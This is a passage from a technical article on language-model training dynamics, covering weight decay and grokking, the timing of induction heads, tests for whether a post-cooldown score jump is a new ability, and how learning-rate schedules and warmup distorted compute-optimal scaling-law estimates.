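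Varying the weight decay after memorisation is the easiest way to tell these cases apart. If doubling the decay roughly halves the remaining delay, weight shrinkage is a plausible explanation for the delay. If the delay stays the same or grows, the formula is unsuitable for dating the jump.

### Models that see most of their data once

Grokking, as these experiments define it, requires a long period in which the network solves the training examples but not new ones. A large language model trained for about one pass over its data has little opportunity for this because each batch is new text, so the loss on the next batch is already close to a test of generalisation. *Grokking modular arithmetic* reports an earlier argument that grokking should not occur with unlimited data. In the March experiments, networks trained with ample data on a task called sparse parity learned the training and unseen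 examples at the same time in all 15 runs.

Real training sets contain duplicates, and developers often repeat small collections of high-quality text. A model could memorise the repeated text early and learn the rule behind it later, while the loss on the rest of the data looked normal.

Even without grokking, the product of learning rate and weight decay sets a timescale for any model trained with AdamW. Rearranging the AdamW update, with $u_n$ again for the optimizer's direction, gives

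$$w_{n+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_n + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_n}{\lambda}\right).$$

The weights are therefore a moving average of past update directions, scaled by $1/\lambda$. Each update's contribution fades to 37% of its original size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. In the modular addition runs with a weight decay of 1.0, this timescale was 1,000 steps. At the peak learning rate of the LLM-jp-4 run, it was about 33,000 steps, or 70 billion tokens.

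Weight decay shrinks the direct contribution of each update, including any excess in the weights that later gradients do not maintain. The model can still retain what it learned from the text behind that update, because later updates depend on the weights that earlier text produced, and later text reinforces much of the same knowledge.

The first phase of the LLM-jp-4 run lasted about 90 weight-decay timescales, so any excess weight from early training would have disappeared long before the end. Weight decay is therefore a doubtful explanation for the timing of jumps late in such a run. For example, the unexplained rise in the Index model's exam scores began after a trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, which would be about 14 timescales into training with settings like those of LLM-jp-4. Weight decay could set the timing of a jump that late only if something restarted the process,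 such as memorising a newly introduced dataset.

In fine-tuning, the weight-decay timescale is usually far longer than the run. It is a million steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of 0.1. Fine-tuning repeats examples, so a model may memorise them and generalise later, but weight decay would have almost no time to cause that later generalisation.

Evidence from larger models shows that weight decay has slow effects, but not that it determines when abilities suddenly appear. For example, the late gains from temporary weight decay under Muon were gradual changes in loss.

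One result suggests that the norm formula should not carry over directly to language models. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues matched the effective learning rates of language models trained with and without weight decay, the loss curves almost coincided. Weight decay seemed to act mainly through that rate, much as Lyle and colleagues propose for grokking. If it had also steered the models towards solutions with smaller weights that generalised better, the curves should have separated. But the curves show average loss, which could hide a delayed change in one narrow skill.

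Developers could look for a delayed jump in a language model by planting a small arithmetic task in ordinary training text, repeating half of its questions and keeping the other half out of the training data. They could then train with two values of weight decay and two schedules, using several seeds for each combination, to see whether accuracy on the unseen questions rises at the same value of learning rate times weight decay, summed over training steps. They would also need to record the effective learning rate, because changing the weight decay alters both it and this sum.

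## Testing whether a jump is a new ability or one that was already there

A cooldown can reveal progress that a high learning rate was hiding. In grokking, the jump instead comes when a general solution replaces a memorised one. To tell these cases apart in a language model, it helps to start with jumps that a cooldown can't explain. The best-studied one comes in the first few billion tokens of training, and researchers know a good deal about what changes inside the model.

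### Induction heads

Attention heads in a language model give each earlier token a weight and bring information to the current position, mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records which token came before each one.

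*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training. It measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never gained much in-context learning.

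The schedule is unlikely to be the cause, because no planned change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay happened in that window. The models also became better at completing repeated phrases but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" when "Mrs Dursley" had come before. We would expect this pattern if they had started to apply a new rule, and it looks unlike a reduction in noise.

Olsson and colleagues then moved the jump by changing the architecture. An attention head decides which tokens to weight by comparing the current token with each earlier token's key, a list of numbers that describes that token. In the modified models, every key could include some of the previous token's key:

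$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. Each key can now carry information about the preceding token, so an induction head no longer needs help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models gained in-context learning, and deeper models gained it earlier than before.

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, with only 15 checkpoints per model and no removal experiments, so another mechanism that formed at the same time may account for part of the gain.

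### Earlier in steps, later in tokens

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the timing before training starts. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size $B$ (in sequences) and the length $C$ of each sequence (in tokens), and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. The number of steps before induction heads start to form was close to

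$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

Each step uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

Batch size appears with opposite signs in the two formulas. With sequences of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16, the formulas put the transition at about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, it comes at about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens. The larger batch makes the ability appear earlier when plotted against steps but later when plotted against tokens. A claim that a change in training shifted a jump therefore has to specify which axis it refers to.

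The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it leaves open whether the schedule also affects the timing. It could in some models, such as Pythia. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 390 steps. Warmup lasted until step 1,430, so the heads would start to form while the learning rate was still rising. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports another early change in Pythia, a reorganisation of the layer that turns the model's internal state into predictions. It peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, a window that includes the end of warmup. This overlap doesn't show that warmup caused either change, but it is a reason to repeat the run with a different warmup.

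### Abilities that emerge at random times

In the Pythia experiments of June 2026, runs that differed only in their random seed learned the same short task at widely different steps. Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what changed inside the model by comparing, for each task, the first checkpoint that got the answer right with the one before it. They copied the later checkpoint's attention weights into the earlier one, one head at a time, and identified the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right token. Copying the weights of all 16 together recovered most of the jump.

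The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the relevant information once its heads attended to the right positions, but they did not yet do so. Whether the ability was "already there" depends on what we count, since the earlier model could not do the task without help from the later one. The method is also limited because the heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt used to test them. And most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so something could form between two checkpoints without being observed.

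The randomness seems to conflict with the formula for induction heads, because the timing hardly varied when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds each. But they recorded when heads began to attend to the right earlier token in random text, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the model's top choice became correct on one prompt. The timing of the first event could be consistent across seeds even if the timing of the second is not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a study in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

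### Progress during a plateau

A model may still be changing while its score is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a model with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers in a list, with sums wrapping around at 17. They used a constant learning rate, no weight decay and new data in every batch. The loss still stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so an abrupt jump can happen without a learning-rate schedule or memorised data.

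In this task, researchers know which positions the head should attend to. The share of attention on those positions rose gradually from almost zero to almost 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start, the plateau became shorter, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. Starting with the attention weights of a fully trained model also shortened training considerably, but starting with a trained model's other layers did not help.

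*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found similar progress in models learning addition, multiplication and other procedures. The models had learned useful intermediate quantities before the loss dropped sharply. Many of these were no longer detectable after the drop, so an early sign of an ability may not be part of how the trained model performs the task.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain how gradual changes can add up to a sudden one. Their two-layer model saw two pictures with labels, then had to give the label for a third picture that matched one of them. For a long stretch, it chose between the two labels at random, before its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to 99.99%. By fixing parts of the model's internal activity throughout training, they identified three smaller circuits that each developed smoothly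 and whose interaction produced the jump. As with all-or-nothing scoring, several parts must all work, but here the parts are inside the model, so changing the scoring rule would not remove the jump.

### Seven tests

Suppose a score jumps late in a run, during a cooldown that also introduces new data. The cooldown may have revealed an ability the model already had, the new data may have taught it, or a new circuit may have formed then for other reasons. The table shows the expected result in each case. Developers should change only one thing at a time, so if they move the cooldown, the new data should still arrive at the original step.

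| Test | Cooldown uncovered the ability | New data taught it | A new circuit formed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the cooldown earlier or later | jump moves with the cooldown | jump stays with the data | jump stays near the same step | run on scores and loss |
| Hold the learning rate constant past the jump | jump disappears or comes much later | jump remains | jump remains | run on scores |
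| Average weights from before the jump | average shows much of the gain | no gain | little or no gain | run on scores, but not for a known circuit |
| Raise the learning rate again afterwards | score falls, then returns after a second cooldown | score mostly stays while the new data continue | score dips, then recovers | run on loss; the rest is theory |
| Repeat with other seeds | every run jumps at the cooldown | every run jumps when the data arrive | runs may jump at different steps | run for circuits; the rest is theory |
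| Plot against summed learning rate | jump looks steeper, and different schedules do not line up | jumps line up with the data | different schedules roughly line up | theory, with some evidence from grokking |
| Look inside for the circuit | circuit works before the cooldown | circuit forms after the data arrive | circuit forms during the jump | run for early jumps; unclear for cooldowns |

The causes can also combine. New data may lead a circuit to form, or a cooldown may let the model finish a circuit that noise was disrupting. In the second case, the jump would move with the cooldown even though the ability is new, and only the last test in the table could show that it wasn't already there.

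### Moving the cooldown or leaving it out

The three LLM-jp-4 forks are the clearest case of a jump that follows the cooldown. Liu and colleagues saw scores rise in the same way when they began another cooldown after about 10 trillion tokens, without changing the data mix at that point. The rise was steepest on GSM8K and on a set of hard reasoning problems that the model solved step by step.

That GSM8K result differs from OLMo 2's, where a cooldown on the original data did not improve maths. The earlier training data may explain why. LLM-jp-4 had by then trained for nearly 4 trillion tokens on a mix with extra maths and code, and a cooldown can only reveal what a model has already learned. But OLMo 2's cooldown also started from a learning rate well below its peak, so the two experiments differ in more than their data.

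Holding the learning rate constant is a useful check because time spent at a low rate can matter as much as the fall. *Linger and Lose* (2026) studied small models with weights stored at very low precision, which suddenly lost memorised facts as the learning rate fell. When the researchers held eight copies from before the collapse at a constant rate between $1\times10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$, all eight collapsed even though the rate was no longer falling. To explain a sudden gain, developers could likewise hold one copy of a model at the peak rate and another at the rate where the jump began. If the second copy still jumps, the model needed time at that rate, not a continuing decline.

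The two-by-two comparison is the main test for jumps blamed on data. Researchers can also remove data from the window in which an ability emerges. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) masked 95% of the training samples in the window for induction heads, and the heads continued to develop. The most influential samples also worked equally well when they came from other stages of training, which is evidence against a sudden trigger in the data. Data can still affect the timing. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), induction circuits in models with about a billion active parameters reached their final size after about 6 billion tokens on one text collection and 20 to 23 billion on another, though the architectures also differed.

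### Averaging weights and raising the rate again

If an average of checkpoints from before the jump scores about as well as the model after it, the ability was already in the weights. A low score is harder to interpret, because averaging may recover only part of a cooldown's benefit and also blurs any circuit that is still forming across those checkpoints.

Raising the learning rate again tests whether the gain depends on a low rate. In the experiments behind the annealing law, when the learning rate went back up, the loss also rose after a lag. An ability that was already there and only uncovered by the cooldown should fade in the same way, back to the level of a run that never cooled down, and a second short cooldown should restore it. A newly formed circuit should survive the higher rate, as induction heads survive many billions of tokens at high learning rates.

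*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that raising the learning rate causes spikes in the loss, from which training recovers only slowly. Scores may therefore fall at first whatever caused the jump, so developers should wait until the loss is back at the level of the constant-rate run before they compare scores. *Linger and Lose* gives an example of a lasting change in this test. It returned three collapsed low-precision models to a safe constant rate, and they did not regain the lost knowledge within the period tested.

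### Other seeds and another axis

If runs with the same schedule and data jump at very different steps, neither the cooldown nor the arrival of new data can explain the timing alone. Jumps at the same step are less informative, because circuits such as induction heads also form at nearly the same step in every run. The test requires repeating the run from the start, because copies of a late checkpoint may share a circuit that has already partly formed.

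The reason to plot against summed learning rate is theoretical. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives how long an induction head takes to emerge in a simplified model that learns in infinitely small steps. In that limit, elapsed time equals summed learning rate, so two runs with different schedules should jump at the same summed learning rate. A jump uncovered by a cooldown should look even steeper on this axis, because a cooldown takes up a smaller share of the summed learning rate than of the tokens.

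The timing of jumps in real models will probably track summed learning rate only roughly, as it does in grokking networks. In the formula by Aoyama and colleagues, the step at which induction heads form also depends on batch size, even when the learning rate is the same, so this plot is only useful for runs with equal batch sizes.

Changing the length of warmup would provide a test that needs little compute, since the run could stop after a few billion tokens. While the learning rate rises linearly, its sum over steps grows with the square of the step number. If induction heads in a Pythia-like model start to form at step 390 of a 1,430-step warmup, halving the warmup should move their start to about step 276 if only the sum matters, or leave it at step 390 if only the number of steps matters.

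### A straight line between two checkpoints

Two measurements of the loss seem to favour the view that a cooldown only uncovers. In the first, Hägele and colleagues took the weights before and after a cooldown and blended them in varying proportions:

$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The loss fell smoothly along the whole line, much as it had during the cooldown, so the model did not have to cross a region of higher loss to reach its final state. They conclude that the cooldown takes the model down into a basin connected to where it already was.

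This is what we would expect if the cooldown only removed noise, but a new ability could produce the same result. The loss averages over all kinds of text, and Olsson and colleagues point out that the emergence of a skill such as arithmetic would be almost invisible in it. A circuit could therefore form somewhere along the line without visibly changing the loss. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a hump in the loss between two models suggests that they work differently, but its absence does not guarantee that they work the same way.

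### The edge of stability

The second measurement is how close training comes to becoming unstable. Neural networks often train at the "edge of stability", where the learning rate is close to $2/h$, the stability limit from the explanation of warmup. Here $h$ is the steepest curvature of the loss.

In October 2026, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* tested this at more than 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers replaced the loss with a simple curved approximation. They removed its downward curvature because that would cause divergence at any learning rate. They then simulated training on the approximation at several learning rates to find the lowest one that made the weights diverge. At many checkpoints with a high learning rate, this lowest rate was close to the one used in the actual training.

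When the learning rate dropped, training moved away from the edge because the critical rate was now higher than the learning rate. After some smaller drops, the critical rate gradually fell until training was at the edge again, but after a large enough drop, training did not return to the edge during the observed run. The fall in the critical rate may help explain the spikes that follow a rise in the learning rate, because going back to the old peak after the critical rate has fallen to match a lower learning rate pushes training well past the edge.

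The results fit the idea that a cooldown stops the model from bouncing between the steep walls of a valley. But the study measured curvature, not abilities, so it does not show that this causes jumps in scores. The model also keeps learning after it leaves the edge of stability, and it could form a new circuit then.

### Looking for the circuit

Researchers can directly show whether a circuit existed before the cooldown only by looking inside the model. This is easy for induction heads, because researchers can feed the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it and check whether any head attends to the right earlier token. Little is known about what changes inside a model during a cooldown. Dremov and colleagues examined whether a model's internal features improved during this stage, but they reached no useful conclusion and consider the internal changes unclear.

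*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed several circuits through the training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, including two cooldowns on curated data. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about copying colours. The most informative task required the model to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. Before the cooldowns, removing the circuit for this task caused 50% to 70% damage on the study's measure. Afterwards, removing it caused only 9% to 13%. The model had apparently come to rely on other parts, which is a bigger change than we would expect if the cooldowns had only removed noise. But the data changed at the same time as the learning rate, so the new data may be responsible.

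Repeating this analysis on a cooldown with unchanged data would remove that doubt. The method of Baherwani and colleagues would suit it, with the checkpoint before the cooldown replacing the failed one and the cooled-down model replacing the successful one. If the relevant heads already attend to the right positions before the cooldown, the attention part of the circuit was there, and the cooldown made its output more reliable. If replacing a few heads' attention weights produces most of the gain, the model learned during the cooldown which positions to attend to. The test needs a narrow skill with a known answer, such as repeating a sequence, because a benchmark like GSM8K probably draws on many circuits, some old and some new.

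## Fitting scaling laws to runs with different schedules

To forecast how a larger model will perform, developers fit a formula to the losses of many smaller runs. If some of those runs were further through their learning-rate schedules than others, the difference can distort the formula and the forecast. Something like this happened in the best-known dispute about scaling laws, although warmup contributed more to the error than the decay that researchers had blamed.

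### How the best model size grows with compute

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Researchers find the best compromise by training models of several sizes with the same amount of compute and noting which size gives the lowest loss. Repeating this for many budgets gives roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes:

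$$N^* \propto C^{a}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{1-a}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5, the best model size and amount of data grow at the same rate. If $a$ is larger, most extra compute should go into a larger model, and the number of tokens per parameter falls as $C^{1-2a}$.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls $a$ the allocation exponent, to distinguish it from the loss exponent, which describes how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. A schedule can change the loss considerably while barely changing $a$.

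### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a conjecture about decay

Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential estimate in 2020. They measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to allow for batches that were too large for their small models. Under the adjusted law, with ten times as much compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built very large models in the following years and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion.

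In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated $a$ in three ways, obtaining 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had used. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

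Hoffmann and colleagues also suggested why Kaplan's estimate was too high. Kaplan and colleagues used the same cosine schedule, planned for 130 billion tokens, for every run and took the losses for shorter training from intermediate checkpoints. The loss at such a checkpoint is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there, so short training looked less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had contributed to the advice to favour model size over data. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

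### What more than 900 runs showed

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and correcting one thing at a time. They analysed more than 900 runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. Each row of the table keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate without decay.

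| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup corrected | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

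The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute. The layer accounts for 8% of the relevant weights in the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained but 94% in the smallest, so leaving it out understates the small models' compute by up to a factor of 15.

The fixed warmup also distorted the results, mainly for small models. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, at every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model should finish training after about 100 million tokens. By then it is 200 steps into the warmup, and the learning rate has reached only 7% of its peak. For a 901-million-parameter model, the same warmup takes up 9% of the run.

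On a small budget, an even smaller model did better because it could train for longer, so the warmup took up less of the run. The best size therefore came out too small at low budgets and about right at high ones, which made the fitted line of model size against budget too steep. Porian and colleagues corrected this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it has parameters. Topollai and Choromanska later found that longer runs need longer warmups, which is consistent with this fix.

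Matching the decay to each run's length had a much smaller effect. At the budgets Porian and colleagues studied, the best runs under Kaplan's method never exceeded 10 billion tokens, by which point the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Those runs therefore trained at a nearly constant rate. When Porian and colleagues gave each run its own cosine decay to 1% of the peak, the experiment took twice as much compute, and the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571.

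The last correction tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging settings. With Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens, small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The tuned batches ranged from 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. Since this final setup had no learning-rate decay, the effect of tuning is best measured from 0.602 rather than 0.571. Counting the last layer then accounts for 0.129 of the total fall, correcting the warmup for 0.104 and tuning for 0.105.

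Tuning has about the same effect whatever the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but kept Kaplan's warmup and way of counting, the exponent fell by 0.118, to 0.717.

If decay lowers the loss of every model trained with compute $C$ by the same amount $g(C)$, the same model size minimises both $L$ and $L - g(C)$. This is why decay can have so little effect on $a$. A fixed warmup does change the best model size, because it raises the loss of some models at a given budget far more than others.

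Learning-rate decay still lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets, but by almost nothing at the largest. Hoffmann and colleagues' conjecture about the schedule was therefore right if it covers warmup, but Porian and colleagues think it referred to decay, because the supporting experiment varied only the decay.

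These runs are small, and the largest budget in the main experiment was about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's. The final law still predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's when extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget. Each of the problems also shrinks with scale, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the model and a fixed warmup becomes a negligible part of the run.

### A second explanation

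Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to the way Kaplan counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the layers tied to the vocabulary. From the list of Chinchilla's model sizes, Pearce and Song found that the total number of parameters is approximately

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

where $N$ leaves those layers out. The vocabulary layers hold 83% of the parameters when $N$ is 1 million, half when it is about 10 million and under 5% when it is 1 billion. Pearce and Song put this relation into Chinchilla's loss formula and simulated training curves for models in Kaplan's size range. A straight-line fit to the simulated results gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used.

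They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary layers. The decay schedule hardly affected the exponent here either. Training each model once gave 0.49 with no decay and 0.46 with a matched cosine decay. Training each model six times to different lengths, each with its own decay, gave 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues had expected the change from one decayed run to six to lower the exponent.

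The two papers agree about decay but not about warmup, which Pearce and Song did not identify as a cause. One reason may be that they set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73, not the original 0.88. Another may be that their models were tiny, so the vocabulary layers made up such a large share of the parameters that miscounting them could account for the whole gap. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, close to Kaplan's range, so their work is the better test of what went wrong in 2020.

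### What the wrong exponent would do to a model

Small differences in $a$ grow quickly under extrapolation. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 give recommended model sizes that differ by a factor of

$$10^{4\times(0.835-0.497)} \approx 22.$$

Suppose both laws give an optimum of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens at a budget of $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations. The table shows the optimum each law gives with 10,000 times as much compute. The losses come from the formula and constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

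| | Exponent 0.835 | Exponent 0.497 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.2 trillion | 97 billion |
| Tokens | 91 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.04 | 21 |
| Predicted loss | 2.03 | 1.90 |

The gap of 0.13 nats is twice what the falling learning rate contributed in the earlier worked example. The gap is 0.09 nats with constants that other researchers later re-estimated from the same data. Both figures are rough because a model with 2.2 trillion parameters lies far outside the range of the fit.

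Counting the last layer accounts for a factor of 3.3 in the 22-fold difference in recommended size, and the warmup and the tuning each account for a factor of about 2.6. Matching the decay would change the recommended size by a factor of only 1.3.

### When an unfinished run can stand in for a finished one

Porian and colleagues reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so runs without a cooldown seem good enough for choosing a model size. To forecast the finished model's loss, developers also need to know how much a cooldown would lower it. If that reduction were always the same, they could fit the law to checkpoints without a cooldown and apply one correction at the end.

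*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* recommended this in December 2025. It tested models of 25 and 85 million parameters and found that a cooldown over the last 20% of training produced a gain of 2.45% (±0.14 points). The cooldown didn't change the best learning rate or batch size. The gain seemed to hold for models of 3 and 10 billion parameters, but that comparison used an extrapolated estimate of the loss without a cooldown.

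In 2024, by contrast, Tissue and colleagues had found that the gain from a cooldown grew with both the number of steps and the size of the model, so they multiplied the cooldown term in their annealing law by a power of $N$. They had trained models of several sizes for several lengths, with either a constant learning rate or a cooldown over the last 10% of steps.

In August 2026, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues retested the claim in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, using ordinary next-token models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They cooled down runs at lengths from 6 to 200 billion tokens, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gain was larger with higher learning rates and smaller batches, and it tended to grow with run length. It was also consistently larger for bigger models with the same settings.

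The best learning rate was also up to four times higher after the cooldown than before it. Before the cooldown, the lowest rate tested always gave the lowest loss, so a developer who tuned the learning rate on unfinished runs would have chosen one that was too low.

Forecasts that assume a cooldown always lowers loss by 2.45% are too high by 0.011 nats for Yano and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.062 nats for their 8-billion-parameter model.

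Part of the conflict may come from what each team held fixed. The extra loss at a high learning rate is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the diffusion experiments, the best batch size grew almost as fast as the number of tokens, while the best learning rate grew much more slowly. Under the laws fitted to those experiments, training on ten times as many tokens would cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by about 70%. That could cancel a gain that would otherwise grow with the length of the run. Tissue and colleagues state their law for a fixed peak learning rate and batch size, so this cancellation does not occur.

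The length of the cooldown may matter too. With the constants in the worked example, the cooldown term of the annealing law lowers the loss by 0.047 nats after 2,000 steps, 0.069 after 6,000 and 0.078 after 20,000, with an upper limit of 0.082. The gain would therefore appear to grow with length in a study of short runs and to level off in a study of long ones.

Neither point explains why the best learning rate changed in one set of experiments and stayed the same in the other. The diffusion models are not next-token models, and the researchers used a method designed to keep the best learning rate the same across model sizes. Settling this would require training next-token models at several sizes, once with fixed settings and once with settings retuned for each run, and measuring the loss with and without a cooldown each time. Until then, the evidence from ordinary language models favours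 the view that the gain from a cooldown varies.

Checkpoints from the middle of a cosine run are a worse substitute for finished runs than constant-rate checkpoints are. Their loss is higher than that of a finished run of the same length, but this gap closes by the end of the run, so the loss curve of a single run falls more steeply than a line through finished runs would. When Hoffmann and colleagues searched all their training curves for the lowest loss at each amount of compute, every point they selected came from the last 15% of its run.

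### Loss curves that collapse onto one shape

Unfinished runs are more useful when they are all unfinished to the same degree. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Shikai Qiu and colleagues rescaled the loss curves of models of different sizes. Let $x$ be the fraction of training completed, $T$ the total number of steps and $L_*$ the loss that no amount of training would remove. Then

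$$\frac{L(xT)-L_*}{L(T)-L_*} \approx \Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is nearly the same curve for every model. When the learning rate decayed to zero as a fixed function of $x$, the rescaled curves agreed more closely over as much as the last half of training than repeated runs of one model did. Dividing by each run's own final loss makes this possible, because it cancels much of the luck that affects a whole run.

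Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, set out the conditions for the curves to collapse. The runs need the same number of tokens per parameter, the same optimizer and the same shape of schedule. The learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps $T$ should also be the same, so that every run lasts for the same number of weight-decay timescales. They recommend lowering both the peak learning rate and the weight decay in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a run four times as long uses half of each. They also leave out an initial stretch of training and fit $L_*$ as an adjustable offset, both of which make the curves agree more closely.

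If the loss curves collapse onto one shared curve, the losses at any fixed fraction of training follow a scaling law with the same loss exponent as the final losses. Developers can then learn how quickly the loss falls with compute from runs that are all, say, 60% complete. Checkpoints at the same token count don't work for this because they lie at different points on the shared curve.

The formula also bears on the dispute over the cooldown. Rearranging it gives the fall in loss between any fraction $x$ and the end of the run:

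$$L(xT)-L(T) \approx \bigl[\Phi(x)-1\bigr]\bigl[L(T)-L_*\bigr].$$

Under matched settings, the fall in loss during the cooldown should be a constant share of the reducible loss, not of the total loss. Since the final loss gets closer to $L_*$ as models grow, the fall should shrink in nats. This is consistent with the cooldown's gain growing with scale under fixed settings, because a collapse requires the settings to change with scale.

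Bu and colleagues used the method to forecast whole loss curves. They predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout training, using models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters. They then applied the method to published curves from Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token. They fitted the curve's shape to much smaller models and to the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints, all from the first 23% of training. Their forecast for the other checkpoints was off by 0.34% on average, and their forecast of the final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value.

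That last figure, an error of 0.3% in the total loss, makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Microsoft's own scaling law, which the forecast used for the final losses, attributes most of the loss to a part that training cannot remove. The error is about 2% of the part that training can reduce.

A shared curve provides a baseline for studying jumps. A steep drop at the same fraction of training in every model probably comes from the schedule, or from data introduced at that point. If one model leaves the shared curve while the others stay on it, the schedule is unlikely to be the cause. The comparison needs fairly large models, since Bu and colleagues recommend at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100 tokens per parameter.

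### A checklist for fitting

1. Fit one training recipe at a time. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treat every fit as valid only for a particular optimizer, schedule, batch size and way of choosing settings. They drop runs with other recipes from published collections before fitting.

2. Count the compute of every layer, including the last, and state which parameters $N$ includes. Pearce and Song recommend using the total.

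3. Lengthen the warmup with the model or the run, and check that the best runs end well after it. In the corrected experiments by Porian and colleagues, the best run was always at least five times as long as its warmup.

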